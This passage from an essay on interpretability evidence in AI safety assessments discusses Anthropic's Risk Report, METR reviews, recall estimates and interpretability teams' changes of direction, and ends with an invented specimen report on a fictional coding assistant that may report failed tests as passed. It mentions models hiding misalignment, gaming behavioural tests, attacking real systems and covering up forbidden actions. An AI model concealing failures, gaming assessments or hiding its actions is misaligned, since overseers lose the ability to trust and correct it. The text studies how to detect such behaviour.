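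Even so, the same high-access project led to a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A clear statement about redactions is useful even when little is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Developers can also publish their own assessment alongside an independent report, as Anthropic did for the UK cybertesting incident, so that readers can compare the two accounts.

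### Internal evidence in Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 shows how internal evidence can form part of a full safety argument. It argues in eight claims that the risk from misalignment is low. Claim 3 is that there is very unlikely to be "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning serious, undetected misalignment that is not limited to particular contexts.

Anthropic gives four reasons for claim 3. It considers such misalignment unlikely based on its experience with earlier models (claim 3.1), and somewhat unlikely based on its experience with adversarially designed training (3.2) and on the specific training these models received (3.3). It also considers such misalignment unlikely given the alignment assessment (3.4). Claim 3.4 draws partly on internal evidence, because Anthropic's alignment assessments combine behavioural tests with white-box work.

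"Very unlikely" is a stronger claim than any of these four judgements, which is reasonable only if the judgements are at least partly independent. Suppose experience with earlier models suggests a 10% chance of hidden misalignment, and the assessment never raises false alarms but misses 30% of cases. If the assessment finds no misalignment, the chance falls to about 3%. If a second check that misses half of cases also finds none, the chance falls to about 1.6%, provided the two fail independently. If the second check always misses whatever the first one missed, the chance stays at about 3%.

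In a report from February 2026, Anthropic had given internal evidence a narrower role. It listed interpretability investigations, along with tests of evaluation awareness and sabotage ability, as evidence that the model could not undermine the alignment assessment. In that role, internal evidence has to show that the model was not gaming the behavioural tests, but it does not have to reveal every aim the model might have. Researchers can measure recall by training models to game the tests and checking how often their methods detect it.

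In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. Redwood Research published a post questioning how much the assessment showed. It quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Anthropic argued that the assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model, which is a claim about recall.

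Anthropic's audit caught all three saboteurs in its later test, but that result is compatible with a recall as low as 37%. At that recall, a clean result would lower a 10% suspicion only to about 6.5%. A higher recall estimate may be justified, but it would need evidence beyond this test.

Anthropic also lists limitations that weaken claim 3.4. Besides underestimating evaluation awareness, it may have underestimated covert capabilities, and the models' propensities may change suddenly with scale. A sudden change would make recall estimates from earlier models outdated. The Risk Report also includes Claude's review of the argument, which deserves little weight here because a misaligned model might approve a flawed case for its own alignment.

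METR reviewed this argument in October, before the wider access began. Jurkovic and colleagues call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process. Reviewers who see only a company's internal report can judge whether its conclusions follow from the evidence described, but they need the underlying data to check whether a probe's threshold was correct or whether the transcripts were typical.

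### Arguments about how much internal evidence should count

The case for requiring internal evidence has grown as models have improved. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI similarly found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An assessment that relies on written reasoning may therefore miss more problems, with no sign of this in the transcripts.

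Internal evidence can be worth requiring even if it is no better than behavioural evidence, because the two may miss different cases. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes a strategy of many largely independent lines of defence, including interpretability audits, behavioural red-teaming and monitoring after release. Two methods that each miss 30% of cases would together miss 9% if their failures were independent.

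In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) agree that internal evidence is useful but argue that it should not decide whether a system may be used. They point out that society relies on exams, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence when it allows surgeons to operate, not on a theory of their cognition. They also cite a clinical study that found a 53-point gap between how well a model's internal representations revealed hazards and how well its outputs did, so finding information inside a model does not ensure that the model acts on it.

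Their alternative, Verification Coverage, scores a specific use 0 or 1 on each of six things: a defined domain, a way to check outputs, monitoring, a responsible party, a route of appeal and a procedure for withdrawal. The lowest score becomes the overall score, so a diagnostic tool with no monitoring plan would fail however well researchers understood its internals. This would be demanding in practice. In a review they cite, only 9% of the documents for AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration included a prospective study of performance after release.

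This standard suits credit scoring or diagnosis, where people notice errors and can withdraw the system. It works less well for hidden aims, because a model that behaves well until it can do irreversible harm gives monitors nothing to detect beforehand. The scoring is also crude, since a monitoring plan earns full marks for existing and being properly documented, even if it would miss most failures.

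Some critics worry that partial understanding makes people overconfident, and Yoo's results support this. The auditor cited 93% of the available SAE entries when they were relevant and 96% when they came from the wrong passage. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a related complaint about NLAs, that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description and that the description may be invented. These are good reasons to insist on controls but weaker reasons to ignore internal evidence, because behavioural tests can create false confidence too.

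How much weight internal evidence deserves depends largely on what the assessors found. If they found a dangerous feature and confirmed by intervention that it drives behaviour, that alone can justify delaying a release. A search that finds nothing cannot prove that the model has no dangerous features, and it should count for very little if nobody has measured how often the method finds such features when they are present.

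### Why two research teams changed direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. It now chooses problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI and that suit its skills. It tracks its progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. The team still does exploratory research, but it sets a time limit and uses a proxy task to validate the results.

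Nanda, the team's leader, supported the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) with an example from Anthropic, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods in research on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet. In an interview with Wiblin, he said he did not see a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to plan this way, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that interpretability has extra overhead but competes with black-box methods on practical measures, so the work that survives may not produce understanding. In assessments, proxy tasks also help less with problems nobody has anticipated, because someone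 has to name the problem first.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026, but for a different reason. Lindsey explains that the team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now gives more priority to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Examples include monitoring misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

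Nanda had doubted that complete understanding was achievable, whereas Lindsey stresses that safety work needs these tools now. Claude and other models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking". Both teams' new priorities should improve evidence about specific behaviours, but they are less likely to produce the complete list of features needed to be confident that something is absent from a model.

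### A specimen report

The coding assistant in the following report, Heron-2, is invented, as are all the figures. The assessors want to know whether Heron-2 reports to users that a test passed when it internally represents the test as failed.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In ordinary coding sessions, Heron-2 knowingly reports a failed test as passed in no more than 1 session in 1,000. |
| Snapshot | The weights released on 3 November 2026, with a recorded checksum. These weights produced all the transcripts and activations in the main sample. |
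| Access | Four outside evaluators had 25 working days with activations, gradients and fine-tuning, but no training data. The developer could redact the report but not veto it, and redacted nothing. |
| Method | A linear probe at layer 40 of 64 read the model's final message. Its threshold flags 1% of honest sessions, and two people review each flag. The team fixed all of this before seeing the main sample. |
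| Transcripts | 12,000 English-language sessions, a random sample from the two weeks after release, with at most one per user. |
| Methods dropped | Probes at layers 30 and 50 had lower AUROCs in development (0.84 and 0.88, against 0.91). No relevant SAE latent recurred across three seeds. An activation oracle's answers changed when the team reworded its questions. |
| Recall | The team trained 200 copies of the model to hide failed tests and examined one such transcript from each. The full procedure caught 84 of 100 copies that did so in common situations, and 33 of 100 that did so only after a rare trigger learned late in training. The lower limits on recall, at 95% confidence, are 77% and 25%. |
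| Causal tests | In the copies, removing the probe's direction reduced false reports from 92% to 31%. Removing random directions with equal side effects reduced them only to 88%. The team has not shown that Heron-2 itself uses this direction. |
| Result | The probe flagged 126 sessions, close to the 120 that its threshold would flag if every session were honest. Reviewers dismissed 123 and could not resolve 3. |
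| Upper limit on the rate | If the 3 unresolved sessions are false alarms: 0.033% for common situations and 0.1% for rare triggers. If all 3 are real: 0.084% and 0.26%. |
| Not examined | Other languages, sessions over 200,000 tokens, later versions of the model, and any form of concealment to which the probe is blind. |
| Conclusion | The evidence supports the claim for concealment in common situations. For rare triggers, it supports the claim only if all 3 unresolved sessions are false alarms. |

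With no real cases, the limit is 3 / (n × r), where r is the lower limit on recall. With three real cases, 7.75 replaces the 3. The combined confidence is at least 90%.

A reviewer with little time should start with the three unresolved sessions, since the conclusion about rare triggers depends on them. The reviewer could replay each session many times with the failed result restated just before the final message. If Heron-2 then reports the failure, it may originally have lost track of the result. If it still reports a pass, concealment becomes more likely.
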